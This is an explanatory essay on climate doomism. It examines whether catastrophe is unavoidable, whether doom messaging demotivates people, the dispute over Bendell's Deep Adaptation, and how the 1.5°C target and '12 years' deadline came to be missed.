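# Climate doomism, active hope and staying motivated in the face of catastrophe

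## What climate doomism is and why people argue about it

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent a climate catastrophe and that action is therefore pointless. People who hold it are called "doomers". Unlike climate deniers, they accept that the planet is warming, but like deniers, they see no point in cutting emissions. *I have no future* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Environmental Sociology*, reports that discussion of doomism among scholars, scientists and journalists had grown over the preceding five years.

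The retired ecologist Guy McPherson is an especially clear case. WBEZ's *Scientists fight climate doom talk* (2022) presents him as an intellectual leader of the movement who does not vote and who publicly predicted that humanity would go extinct in 2026 (he later mentioned 2030). Far more people, though still a minority, hold milder versions of his view. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* surveyed 1,431 Canadians in late summer 2025 and found that 11 to 12% identified as doomers, meaning they thought climate action no longer mattered. Respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians were doomers. The survey came weeks after David Suzuki, the country's best-known environmentalist, had declared the fight against climate change lost, so the 11 to 12% may be a little high for an ordinary year.

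People often use "doomism" as an insult. Szumer (2021), in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*, quotes the climate writer Ketan Joshi calling it "the new denialism". Lamb et al. (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, make the same charge more carefully. They list doomism among arguments that admit the problem but justify doing little about it, alongside claims that someone else should act first or that climate action costs too much.

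Critics of doomism mostly predict that people who think it is too late will stop trying. Alaina Wood, a sustainability scientist who answers doomers on TikTok, told the BBC that activists were giving up and asking, "If it really is too late, why am I even trying?" Others in the movement worry more about complacency. Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist, told Inside Climate News, in *'Doomism' or Reality?*, that "fear and panic have a very useful function", and in 2019 Greta Thunberg asked world leaders to panic rather than hope. The climatologist Michael Mann is the most prominent opponent of doomism, while Bendell (2026), in *The Alarmists Were Right and That Matters Now More Than Ever*, still defends his 2018 premise that it may be too late to avert catastrophe.

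Climate science alone cannot settle this dispute, because much of the dispute is about how a belief affects the person who holds it. Ross ends by asking for research into whether climate doom meaningfully affects climate action at all, though critics had already been asserting for years that it does.

### Two claims and the step between them

Doomism combines the belief that catastrophe is unavoidable with the belief that action is pointless. A person can hold the first belief without the second. Killjoy (2026), in *Beyond Climate Optimism, Beyond Climate Pessimism*, starts from the position that "we're fucked" but urges readers to take fossil fuel infrastructure offline. Killjoy writes that this position has to be "the start of the conversation, not the end of it".

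Killjoy also warns against pessimism, but uses the word to mean the habit of concluding that things will go badly and stopping there. In the plainer sense, pessimism is a low estimate of the chance of a good outcome, which doesn't by itself imply anything about whether to act. The distinction matters because critics sometimes call people doomers when they are only pessimists in this plainer sense. Kalmus objected to this, telling Inside Climate News that someone "working around the clock" for "the coolest possible future" is not a doomer.

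People can also hold the second claim without the first. Lamb et al. group doomism with "change is impossible" under the heading "surrender". This second view holds that society could still physically avert the worst, but that politics and human habit will never allow it. *Discourses of climate inaction undermine public support for 1.5 °C* reports something close to this from workshops across the UK in 2020 and 2021, where members of the public imagined a low-carbon future. Participants strongly supported many of the lifestyle changes in principle, but arguments for delay limited their belief that a fair low-carbon future was possible.

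How does anyone get from the first claim to the second? A little arithmetic makes the step visible. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if a group does nothing, *q* the probability if it acts, and *L* the size of the loss. The expected benefit of acting is then

(*p* − *q*) × *L*

and acting is worth it, on this simple account, when the benefit exceeds the cost. What counts is the gap between *p* and *q*. A campaign that lowers the risk from 90% to 88% does as much good as one that lowers it from 20% to 18%, although the first group is far gloomier than the second. Only when *p* equals *q* is the effort wasted. If catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, both are 100% and the benefit is zero, and that is the reasoning behind the doomer's "therefore".

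The argument that climate action is futile needs two premises that a grim forecast does not supply. The first is that catastrophe is certain, or at least that no action can change its likelihood. The second is that the catastrophe is a single event of fixed size. If the loss can be larger or smaller, action can reduce it even when some catastrophe is certain. However, people who put the risk at 99% often do so because they have watched efforts fail, and in that case their estimate is some evidence about whether the next effort will work. Pessimism and a belief in futility therefore often occur together, but they are separate ideas, and a pessimist has to examine each.

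### Credence, feeling and motivation

People can differ in how probable they think something is (their credence), how they feel about it, and how motivated they are to act. Two people who both put the chance of severe climate damage at 80% may differ in whether they lose sleep over it and whether they join a campaign. In the posts that Inside Climate News quotes, Wood also asked for a distinction between the anxiety of people who are "scared but won't give up" and the anxiety of people who are giving up.

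Most arguments about doomism assume some version of the same sequence. A person hears a forecast, which changes what they believe about whether action works. The forecast and that belief together produce an emotion such as fear, grief or hope, which moves the person to act or to withdraw. If they act, something has to keep them at it for years. Those who warn against doom talk expect a bad forecast to convince people that nothing helps, while those who defend blunt warnings expect fear to lead people to act.

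These steps are listed in this order for convenience, but they may happen in a different one. Someone who already feels hopeless may take a bleaker view of the forecast, and someone who has just helped win a local fight may start to believe in action as a result. A study that measures two of these steps at the same time therefore can't show which came first.

Psychologists call the second step, the belief that action works, an efficacy belief. Personal efficacy is the belief that what I do myself, such as voting, writing a letter or choosing a different heating system, will make a difference. Collective efficacy is the belief that we can make a difference together, whether "we" means a protest group or a country. Someone can hold one belief without the other. It is reasonable, for example, to think that one person's emissions are too small to matter but that a mass movement could change national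 policy.

Fewer than half of US residents who worry a lot about climate change are "extremely" or "moderately" confident that they can affect what governments do about it, according to surveys cited in the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *How to talk to a climate doomer* (2024). Most of the rest are presumably not doomers in the full sense. They may think that plenty could still be done but see no way for people like themselves to get it done.

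Collective efficacy also depends on what people believe about others, so the gap in the Canadian survey matters. A Canadian who believes that four in ten compatriots have given up has less reason to expect a joint effort to succeed than one who knows the figure is nearer one in ten. *I have no future* reports a similar mistake, that the public widely underestimates support for climate action, and correcting it is one of the four messages the paper recommends against doomism.

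### How far the climate forecast supports the first claim

Whether catastrophe is unavoidable depends on what counts as catastrophe. In its latest *Emissions Gap Report* (2026), published in October, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world will now exceed 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, the lower of the two limits governments set in the 2015 Paris Agreement. How far warming goes beyond that is still open. The table gives UNEP's main scenarios; the figure for pledges comes from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

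| If governments ... | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| keep to current policies | 2.8°C by 2100 |
| deliver their latest pledges in full | 2.6°C by 2100 |
| follow UNEP's "below 2°C" scenario | peak of 1.9°C (66% chance of staying within it) |
| follow the lowest scenario still available | peak of 1.7–1.8°C (66% chance), back to 1.5°C by 2100 (about 50% chance) |

Damage rises throughout this range. Warming of 2°C would expose more than twice the share of the population to extreme heat that 1.5°C would, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's coverage of UNEP's findings. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Fortune (2026) that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about a tenth of a degree.

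A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet or a reef, keeps changing under its own momentum and is hard or impossible to restore. These thresholds lie at different temperatures, and the changes beyond them unfold over very different periods, so crossing one does not make the doomer's all-or-nothing view right. Warm-water coral reefs respond quickly, and the University of Exeter's *Global warming must peak below 2C to limit tipping point risks* gives a central estimate of 1.2°C for their threshold, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Warming is already about 1.4°C. Polar ice sheets respond slowly and may withstand a temporary excess of warming better, which is one reason scientists care how long the world stays above 1.5°C as well as how hot it gets. However, parts of the polar ice sheets may already have crossed their tipping points, according to Global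 Tipping Points (2025).

The doomer is close to right about coral reefs. Dawn repeats the estimate that 1.5°C of warming would destroy at least 70% of reefs and 2°C would destroy 99%. The Exeter researchers are more pessimistic and expect that reefs will not survive on any meaningful scale unless temperatures return very quickly towards 1°C, and none of UNEP's scenarios comes near that. There are good grounds for calling catastrophe unavoidable if it means the death of most coral reefs, but calling the end of civilisation unavoidable goes well beyond these figures.

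The projections also depend on policy, so they can change when policies do. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* reports, citing UNEP's 2025 assessment, that the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement pointed to just under 4°C of warming, while those in place ten years later pointed to just under 3°C. Part of that drop comes from changes in method, but UNEP still considers it significant. Projections can also rise, as they did when the research initiative Climate Action Tracker put warming under current policies at 2.7°C in November 2026, up from 2.6°C a year earlier. It judged that collective action had stalled for a fifth year, according to Beament (2026) in *World goes over climate cliff*, which reports both findings.

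*I have no future* states flatly that science does not support doomism. That is true of the physical claim that nothing anyone does can limit warming, but it is a weaker answer to a doomer whose argument is political. To follow the lowest scenario, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, and UNEP calculates that their new pledges, fully carried out, would cut them by 11 to 15%. Someone who understands the physics can conclude from those numbers that governments will miss the target by a wide margin. That conclusion is pessimism about one scenario. It becomes doomism only if the person also decides that the difference between 2.8°C and, say, 2.3°C is not worth anyone's effort, and the evidence that damage increases with warming counts heavily against that.

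### Why the question interests people who expect an AI catastrophe

Some people think AI will probably cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and many of them state the probability as a number, their "P(doom)". They too must decide whether to carry on with their work, change course or stop, and how bluntly to talk about the odds. The climate movement has argued about these questions in public for about a decade, and psychologists have measured parts of the debate, so it is a natural place to look for evidence. It is uncertain how much of that evidence applies to AI, because the best reply to climate doomers relies on the fact that preventing even a tenth of a degree of warming helps, and extinction has no comparable gradations.

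### How to read r and d

Two statistics recur in the research on these questions. The first is correlation, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things go together. At 0 they are unrelated, at 1 they rise in perfect step, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. If a survey found *r* = 0.3 between climate anxiety and protest, and both measures followed a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average anxiety would also protest more than average, compared with 50% by chance. The other 40% or so would be exceptions to the trend.

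A correlation does not show which thing causes which. Anxiety might drive people to protest, protesters might grow anxious from spending so much time on the subject, or knowing a lot about the climate might lead to both.

A standardised difference, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals are spread around their average. Suppose one group reads a gloomy article and another a neutral one, and both then rate their willingness to act from 1 to 7. If the averages are 4.0 and 4.3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores one from the other group about 56% of the time.

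When researchers assign people to the groups at random, the article probably caused any difference too large to be chance. But the result applies only to what they measured, and rating your willingness to act a minute after reading is quite different from spending years as an activist.

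## The dispute between those who warn of doom and those who warn against it

In 2017 New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an essay in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells vividly described what rapid warming could do to people and ecosystems. It became the most-read article in the magazine's history, according to The New Republic. Many scientists complained that it dwelt only on the worst cases, and other critics worried about its effect on readers. Michael Mann warned against feeding "a sense of doom, inevitability and hopelessness", and the environmental journalist Alex Steffen tweeted that dropping "the dire truth" on unsupported readers produces fear rather than action. In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) quoted both and called it odd to censor a conclusion because of how others might react to it.

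These critics were answering different questions: whether the forecast is true, whether hearing it makes people give up, and, if it does, whether anyone should soften it. The truth of a forecast doesn't determine whether it motivates or discourages people, and someone who expects it to discourage them may still think the public has a right to know.

People on both sides let what they want or need to believe shape their view of the facts. Bendell often heard that "it can't be too late to stop climate change", because otherwise nobody would find the energy to keep striving. People who argue this are inferring a fact about the climate from what keeps campaigners motivated. But Bendell's own reasoning has a similar flaw. After observing that people settle on a scenario according to the story they want to live with, he wrote, "I have chosen to interpret the information as indicating inevitable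 collapse."

### Is collapse inevitable?

Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria who works on sustainability in business, posted *Deep Adaptation* online in July 2018 after a management journal turned it down. By his count, readers downloaded it more than half a million times over the next year. *Deep Adaptation* argues that climate change will soon cause society to collapse, and that readers should assume this and plan for it. Bendell later defined collapse as an "uneven ending" of the normal ways in which people get food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. He suggested four questions to plan with: what do we most want to keep, what should we let go of so as not to make matters worse, what could we bring back to help us, and with what and whom should we make peace?

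The paper's scientific part relies on the idea of non-linear change, in which effects no longer rise in proportion to their cause. Bendell argued that such change is probably unstoppable once it starts, and emphasised two processes. When Arctic sea ice melts, the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight, which melts more ice. Warming may also release methane, a strong greenhouse gas, from frozen ground and the seabed.

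Three young scientists who belonged to Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements checked Bendell's claims. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) found that he relied on one researcher, Peter Wadhams, on Arctic ice. Wadhams thought that an ice-free Arctic would add about 0.4°C of warming, half as much as human carbon dioxide had already caused. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt cite research that puts the warming from ice-free summers at 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which has already happened. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, but they did not occur.

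Nicholas and colleagues put methane emissions from Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits at 2 to 10 million tons a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels. People therefore control most of these emissions. They also argue that non-linear change is not necessarily unstoppable. Covid-19, for example, spread exponentially at first, but social distancing slowed it.

Thirteen days after this critique, Bendell released a revised edition that is more cautious than the passages the critics attacked. In the original, he wrote that Wadhams's estimate made the calculations of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, redundant. In the revision, he writes that it would do so "if correct", and mentions scientists who expect less warming from lost ice. He also cites a global review that found no evidence for a sudden, catastrophic release of methane in the near term, though he suspects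 that a shortage of Arctic sensors partly explains that finding. Most importantly, he states that the paper does not prove collapse is inevitable. He calls its inevitability a "personal conclusion", drawn from social and political factors that he had not yet written up.

In his fuller reply, *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, published by openDemocracy, Bendell cites the climatologist Wolfgang Knorr, who thinks climate scientists have only a superficial understanding of how vulnerable modern societies are. If he is right, they can't rule out collapse, but the same ignorance makes it hard for anyone to call it certain. Nicholas and colleagues consider some form of collapse plausible unless governments take enormous measures, but they deny that it is guaranteed. Bendell's reply does not show that it is.

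Bendell also counted 26 misrepresentations in the critique. One important correction was that he had never argued against cutting emissions, and had written that such work was "more critical than ever". Someone who thinks collapse is certain but still wants emissions cut holds only half of the doomer's view. Inside Climate News nevertheless reported that his movement declared efforts to slow climate change futile. Some of his followers do seem to think so. Nicholas and colleagues report that a Deep Adaptation group on Facebook discouraged any discussion of cutting emissions, and Bendell acknowledges that a minority of followers don't see emission cuts as part of Deep Adaptation.

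The novelist Jonathan Franzen based his forecast on politics. In "What If We Stopped Pretending" (The New Yorker, September 2019), he argued that limiting warming to 2°C would require harsh energy conservation worldwide, the right government policies, and overwhelming numbers of people willing to live on much less. He claimed that he could run "ten thousand scenarios" through his mental model of human psychology and never see the target met. In *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature*, Higgins (2022) points out that Franzen has not run these scenarios, yet claims to know how they all end. The model is a judgement about human nature, which Higgins considers incomplete because it leaves out altruism and people's ties to one another.

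Franzen may well be right that warming will exceed 2°C, since current policies lead well past it. But missing that target would bring a "climate apocalypse" only if, as he also believes, the climate passes a "point of no return" somewhere around two degrees and spins out of control. Even Franzen saw "a strong practical and ethical case for reducing carbon emissions". He wanted more of the money spent on adaptation and conservation, and more effort put into local fights that people could realistically win.

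Missed targets are awkward for opponents of doomism too. In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an extract from their book *Science Under Siege* (2025), Mann and Hotez accuse James Hansen, one of the first scientists to predict global warming correctly, of "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. Hansen had tweeted in late 2023 that the 1.5°C and 2°C targets were dead. Mann and Hotez replied that the world could still avoid 1.5°C of warming by cutting emissions rapidly this decade, and that Hansen was confusing government inaction with climate physics.

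That distinction is a good one, and Higgins makes it too, noting that people who call a target technically feasible and people who call it politically implausible are making different kinds of claim and so talk past each other. But UNEP's 2026 report has since confirmed Hansen's view on 1.5°C, though not yet on 2°C.

The essayist Rebecca Solnit objects to the certainty of doom. In *Coming Back from Climate Doomism*, Mazza, an Australian activist and former doomer, quotes Solnit's view that anything could happen and that whether we act "has everything to do with it". Mazza supports this with victories that few people had expected. For example, the Australian Capital Territory has run on renewable electricity since 2019, and in 2021 Western Australia's government agreed to ban logging in native forests.

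Uncertainty refutes the claim that doom is certain, but it doesn't show that action changes the odds. Someone can be unsure whether a storm will hit their town and still be sure that they can't steer it. Solnit needs cases like Mazza's to support the claim that action matters, and those cases show that campaigns sometimes win, but not how often.

### Does talk of doom make people give up?

In *The New Climate War* (2021), Mann wrote that "doomism today arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial". EcoWatch quotes his argument that people would have no reason to act if catastrophic warming were inevitable. In an interview with Barnett in *Urgency and Agency*, he said that many people who fall into despair "would otherwise be the first people on the front lines", whereas deniers were never going to help. Mann regards people who despair as victims rather than enemies.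 His remedy is to pair "urgency and agency" by telling people that the situation is serious and that they can change it.

Mann's claim depends heavily on the word "arguably", because this argument compares only one lost activist with one denier. The total damage also depends on how many people become doomers and how much less they then do. Deniers can also actively oppose climate policy, by voting against it or holding office. Ross's Canadian survey gives a rough idea of how many doomers there are, but not of how many would otherwise have campaigned. In *Hope vs Hopium*, a 2024 conference abstract, Gottlieb finds little evidence that doomism is a serious political obstacle at all.

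Nicholas and colleagues cite a survey of 50,000 people in which those who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or support climate policies. This correlation fits Mann's account, but it could also arise because people who never meant to do much find it comfortable to think it is too late. Nicholas and colleagues also concede that *Deep Adaptation* energises some readers. These readers have noticed how bad the situation looks and how calmly everyone behaves, and they are relieved when somebody finally agrees with them.

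In *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work* (2023), Bendell pointed out that the founders of Extinction Rebellion expected catastrophe and went on to start a wave of protest. "Moodsplainers" is his name for people who tell others how to feel about the climate, including Solnit. He also complains that psychologists tend to ask whether people will recycle more, which treats them as consumers and overlooks what they might do as citizens. That complaint is reasonable, but the founders of a protest movement are by definition people who did not give up, so we can learn nothing from them about readers who withdrew after reading such warnings.

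Mazza's story complicates both sides' arguments. Believing that humanity was more or less doomed did not stop him from working full-time as an environmental activist. But the belief gave him sleepless nights and moments of horror at the bus stop, and he says hope has since made his anxiety less consuming and more productive.

The two sides disagree partly about what protest is for. Nicholas and colleagues argue that civil disobedience would make no sense if collapse were inevitable, because nobody needs to put pressure on a government that is about to fall. Bendell answers in openDemocracy that some people "believe in doing what is right whether or not it will work", and that there is harm to reduce during a collapse as well as before it. The critics' argument applies only to people whose sole aim is to prevent collapse.

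The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. In 2019 Greta Thunberg told world leaders that she did not want their hope. "I want you to feel the fear I do every day", she said, and asked them to act as if their house were on fire. Her listeners had the power to act, and quick action helps in a house fire. In April 2022 a group of researchers called Scientist Rebellion protested in the streets with the slogan "1.5 is dead, climate revolution now!", which they also meant as a call to act. Many young people online took it differently. Alaina Wood, a TikTok communicator, said she got at least a dozen messages a day from children and teenagers asking whether the world would end within ten years, according to Inside Climate News. Researchers have run experiments on doom messages to find out which reaction is more common, since individual stories can't settle that.

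### Do polluters promote doom?

Mann also claims that doomism serves the fossil fuel industry and that the industry knows it. Mann and Hotez call doomism a "twofer" for opponents of climate action because it persuades would-be campaigners that the cause is hopeless and sets them against scientists. Their examples of the second effect come from Twitter, where a self-described doomer with 75,000 followers called Mann and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe "hopium addicts". Activists use "hopium" to mean hope that soothes people and so keeps them from acting.

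Polluters plausibly benefit when campaigners lose heart, but that does not show that they encourage it. In 2022 Mann told Inside Climate News that fossil fuel interests "have actually weaponized doomism". Yet in an interview a year earlier, Scientific American's *Climate Deniers Shift Tactics to ‘Inactivism’*, he said he had "no evidence" that fossil fuel companies were funding people like Guy McPherson, the ecologist who predicts human extinction. He did say that conservative media networks broadcast McPherson's interviews. The magazine later corrected some of the interview's claims about McPherson.

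Mann's other example in that interview was *Planet of the Humans*, a documentary associated with the film-maker Michael Moore. An industry group called the American Energy Alliance spent thousands of dollars promoting it. But the film attacks renewable energy, so the spending shows that the industry will pay to discredit its competitors, which it has reason to do whether or not anyone feels doomed.

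Better evidence comes from what companies post. Jennie Stephens, a professor of climate justice at Maynooth in Ireland, and her co-authors studied tweets that the fossil fuel, plastics and agricultural chemicals industries posted between 2008 and 2023. Grist reports that the messages promoting delay were of four kinds, one of which "surrendered" to the idea that solving climate change isn't feasible. This supports a weaker version of Mann's claim, that these industries have told the public the problem can't be solved. But calling a solution infeasible may mean that it would cost too much or that voters would reject it, and neither is a prediction of catastrophe.

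Other research suggests that fossil fuel companies are not trying to spread doom. *Emissions and evasions*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an analysis of more than half a million posts on X by fossil fuel companies, intergovernmental bodies and campaign groups. The biggest fossil fuel companies ignored discussions of extreme weather, which they probably would not have done if they wanted people to despair, and shared praise for their own sustainability work.

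Mann and Hotez also blame bots and trolls for encouraging the quarrel between doomers and scientists, and Mann told Barnett that Russian bot armies present climate action as either impossible or fake. Scientific American's *Twitter Bots Are a Major Source of Climate Disinformation* reports that bots were over-represented in tweets that doubted climate science or supported Donald Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement. Those tweets express denial rather than doom, and the researchers could not determine who had deployed the bots.

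On this evidence, some polluting industries have spread the view that climate change can't be solved, but nobody has shown that they run a campaign to convince people that catastrophe is unavoidable. Bendell makes the reverse accusation, that makers of renewable energy, nuclear power and electric cars profit from optimism. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, he adds that Thomas Nicholas was affiliated with the UK Atomic Energy Authority in the month that the critique of *Deep Adaptation* came out. This argument has the same defect as Mann's claim and is also beside the point, since an affiliation with a nuclear agency has no bearing on how much methane the Arctic emits.

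### Should speakers soften the message?

Bendell thinks it is wrong to withhold talk of doom even if it discourages many people. He says in openDemocracy that he learned from psychologists to treat the emotional force of bad news as a reason to share it carefully, never as a reason to keep quiet. Out of caution, he still kept fairly quiet himself, and in 2018 he turned down major publishers and television stations because the audience would have had no support in taking the news in. Many people who shared his expectations told almost nobody and campaigned in public for bold emission cuts. By 2020 he had come to think that this reticence deprived people of time to prepare and left the subject to authoritarian politicians who could exploit public unease.

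Mann doesn't ask anyone to hide the truth either. He told Barnett that "the truth is bad enough", and that exaggerating it gives opponents an excuse to dismiss the whole problem. Bill McKibben, who founded the campaign group 350.org, told Inside Climate News that it is worth being honest and trying neither to scare nor to soothe people. Nearly everyone in this dispute claims to favour honesty, but they disagree about what an honest account should include, such as how much of the good news.

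The New Republic reports that Wallace-Wells now considers warming of three or four degrees unlikely, because emissions policies and cheap clean energy have improved the outlook. Kyle Paoletta criticised this new optimism in a cover story for Harper's, and Jag Bhalla then criticised Paoletta for being too optimistic. In The Nation, Wen Stephenson accused people who celebrated the milder projections of "settling for genocide", arguing that even those levels of warming will kill great numbers of poor people.

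Gottlieb rejects the choice between hope and doom and asks whose interests it serves. Gottlieb argues that communicators who prize hope attach reassurances about the energy transition to every alarming piece of research, although governments could easily undo what little progress there has been. They also choose milder words to avoid frightening "the public", which in Gottlieb's view makes climate policy look like the business of a remote elite and so helps right-wing populists. Gottlieb's main charge is that calling people "doomers" mostly serves to silence those who doubt that capitalism can deal with the crisis. Solnit's 2023 Guardian article "We can't afford to be climate doomers", by Gottlieb's account, blamed doomers for a defeat that had not yet happened. Such accusations may sometimes silence people, but Gottlieb infers that this is their purpose from who stands to gain, just as Mann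 does with polluters.

Higgins doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between pessimists and radicals, and calls the boundary "porous". Extinction Rebellion demanded that the UK reach net zero emissions by 2025, and he suggests that hope that depends on a target nobody could meet may not differ much in substance from preaching doom. He also distinguishes between writers whom their critics lump together. Franzen mostly wants to help individuals accept what is coming, while Bendell and Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, want them to organise. Wallace-Wells described terrible futures in order to prevent them. The argument that doom talk makes people passive may apply to readers of writing like Franzen's and not at all to readers of the others.

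In *Climate communication is irrationally hopeful*, a paper from Germany, Leisgang and Schwen (2026) attack hopeful messages. They asked scientists, journalists and activists at panels, workshops and campfire discussions why German-speaking climate debate stays so upbeat. They found that scientists who spoke about tipping points always added that there was light at the end of the tunnel. When the EU's climate service announced in February 2024 that warming had exceeded 1.5°C over a full twelve months for the first time, they saw no media outcry, even though campaigners and business leaders had spent years promising to keep that limit within reach.

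Leisgang and Schwen trace this to a belief that people fall apart when they hear the worst. They cite Solnit's own book against it, *A Paradise Built in Hell*, which describes how survivors of earthquakes and terrorist attacks often organise and help one another. But people who have just lived through a disaster together may respond quite differently from someone reading a forecast alone on a phone. They also credit the phrase "nuclear winter" with helping to create the anti-nuclear movement, but scientists coined it in 1983, when the movement was already decades old. Leisgang and Schwen are fair about the research, acknowledging that some studies favour pleasant feelings while others suggest that people change when they see that they must.

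Their forecast is their weakest point. They write that the question "is not whether collapse will happen or when", which assumes what Nicholas and colleagues dispute. But their advice is close to Mann's. They want people to stop thinking in all-or-nothing terms and to value every tiny fraction of a degree, every refugee who finds a home and every butterfly that breeds in the meadow. Mann likewise wrote that "this game will never be over" when he objected to a UN report author's warning that it was "now or never".

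Mann differs from Leisgang and Schwen on why people should keep trying. His reason is that their efforts change the result. Leisgang and Schwen quote Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who became president, for whom hope was the certainty that something makes sense "no matter how it turns out".

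## What happened to climate targets and deadlines meant to motivate

Governments and campaigners built their public appeals on a 1.5°C limit to warming and the "twelve years" supposedly left to save the planet. These gave people something definite to fight for, but came with no plan for what to say if the world missed them.

### From "within reach" to "unavoidable"

For many years governments aimed to keep warming below 2°C, and they formally adopted this goal at a UN conference in Cancún in 2010. In May 2015 a UN report warned that 2°C was not strict enough to avoid some of the more severe effects, according to Carbon Brief. That December the Paris Agreement added the lower limit of 1.5°C. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, write that this limit seemed more like a rhetorical aspiration at the time. Campaigners widely treated it as the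 limit of safety only after the IPCC reported on 1.5°C in October 2018.

The British hosts of the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow promised to "keep 1.5 alive", and UN officials used similar language for years. In October 2024 UNEP still called the 1.5°C limit "technically possible", though only with enormous emission cuts by 2035, according to Jamaica Observer's *World 'paying terrible price' for climate inaction, says UN boss* (2024). That year was the first calendar year above 1.5°C, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026). It did not breach the Paris limit, because scientists judge long-term warming by a 20-year average, but it made the slogan much harder to defend.

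The UN conceded in stages that warming would exceed 1.5°C. In October 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Guardian, "Let's recognise our failure" (Scroll.in, *'Change course now'*). A week later, he called a temporary overshoot inevitable but said this was "no reason to surrender" (Guterres, 2025, *Secretary-General's video message for the 2025 Emissions Gap Report*). Yet in November, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, told a summit in Brazil that the goal may remain "within reach" (Mogensen, 2026, *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is 'unavoidable'*). On 2 September 2026, UNEP released *Limiting Overshoot*, which WRI's *Statement* (2026) describes as the agency's first report on how likely the world is to pass 1.5°C and what would follow. UNEP wrote, "The policy challenge has shifted from avoiding overshoot to navigating it" (quoted in Argus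 Media, 2026, *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years'*).

UNEP's October 2026 report calls the breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable" but also says that countries can keep the Paris goals within reach, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "within reach" used to mean staying below 1.5°C and now means going above it and coming back by 2100. Asayama and colleagues anticipated this change in 2019. They pointed out that an overshoot creates two possible deadlines, one when the temperature first passes the limit and one when it returns, and that choosing the later one helps policymakers avoid looking as if they have failed.

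The promise to bring warming back below 1.5°C may be as hard to keep as the original promise not to exceed it. A return depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and planting trees could lower temperatures by a tenth of a degree at most, according to *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026). UNEP states in a press release, reprinted in LMD's *UNEP* (2026), that carbon removal can credibly bring warming back below 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C. The Stanford climate scientist Rob Jackson told Borenstein that overshoot and return is absolutely the best hope and absolutely not likely. Officials who call it the best hope without saying it is unlikely will probably have to announce another missed target later.

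### Twelve years to save the planet

On the day the IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), The Guardian (2018) wrote that the world had "only a dozen years" to hold warming to 1.5°C. Two of the report's findings involve 2030, which was twelve years away. The report estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It also found that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030. Neither finding implies that action after 2030 would be too late.

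In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), Myles Allen, a lead author of the report, explained the dates to school strikers. The world had just passed 1°C of warming, and the temperature was rising by a little over 0.2°C a decade, so the remaining half a degree to 1.5°C would take more than twenty years, until about 2040. But the measurements were uncertain, and if warming already stood at 1.2°C and was rising by 0.25°C a decade, the remaining 0.3°C would take twelve years. The well-known twelve-year figure was the early end of a range that ran to 34 years.

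Allen also objected to treating the emissions finding as a grace period. Even halving emissions by 2030 gave only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, so he concluded that "we have to act now".

Politicians cited the deadline without its range or odds. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people saw a world "going to end in 12 years if we don't address climate change". Beto O'Rourke, then running for president, called it "our final chance" and claimed that scientists were "absolutely unanimous", according to The Washington Times. Asayama and colleagues link the same deadline to the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Research institutes in Canada and Germany ran clocks on their websites that counted down to when the allowable emissions would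 run out.

Several prominent climate scientists disliked the 12-year deadline. Kate Marvel, then at NASA, said in Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019) that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off — it's a slope we slide down". Gavin Schmidt, who led a NASA climate institute, called all such time limits "bullshit". Katharine Hayhoe feared that a deadline would make people too relaxed, since twelve years can seem like a long time.

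Asayama and colleagues were more worried about the effects of an approaching deadline. People who are short of time tend to borrow more of it without considering the consequences, and they thought governments might do the same through solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. That could keep the temperature below a target and make the deadline seem to have been met while emissions continued. They also feared that talk of an emergency could help to justify authoritarian rule, and that people would accuse scientists of crying wolf when the expected disaster did not arrive on time. Allen feared that the strikers would react this way, because by 2030 most of them would have lived through another quarter of a degree of warming, which would not feel like Armageddon.

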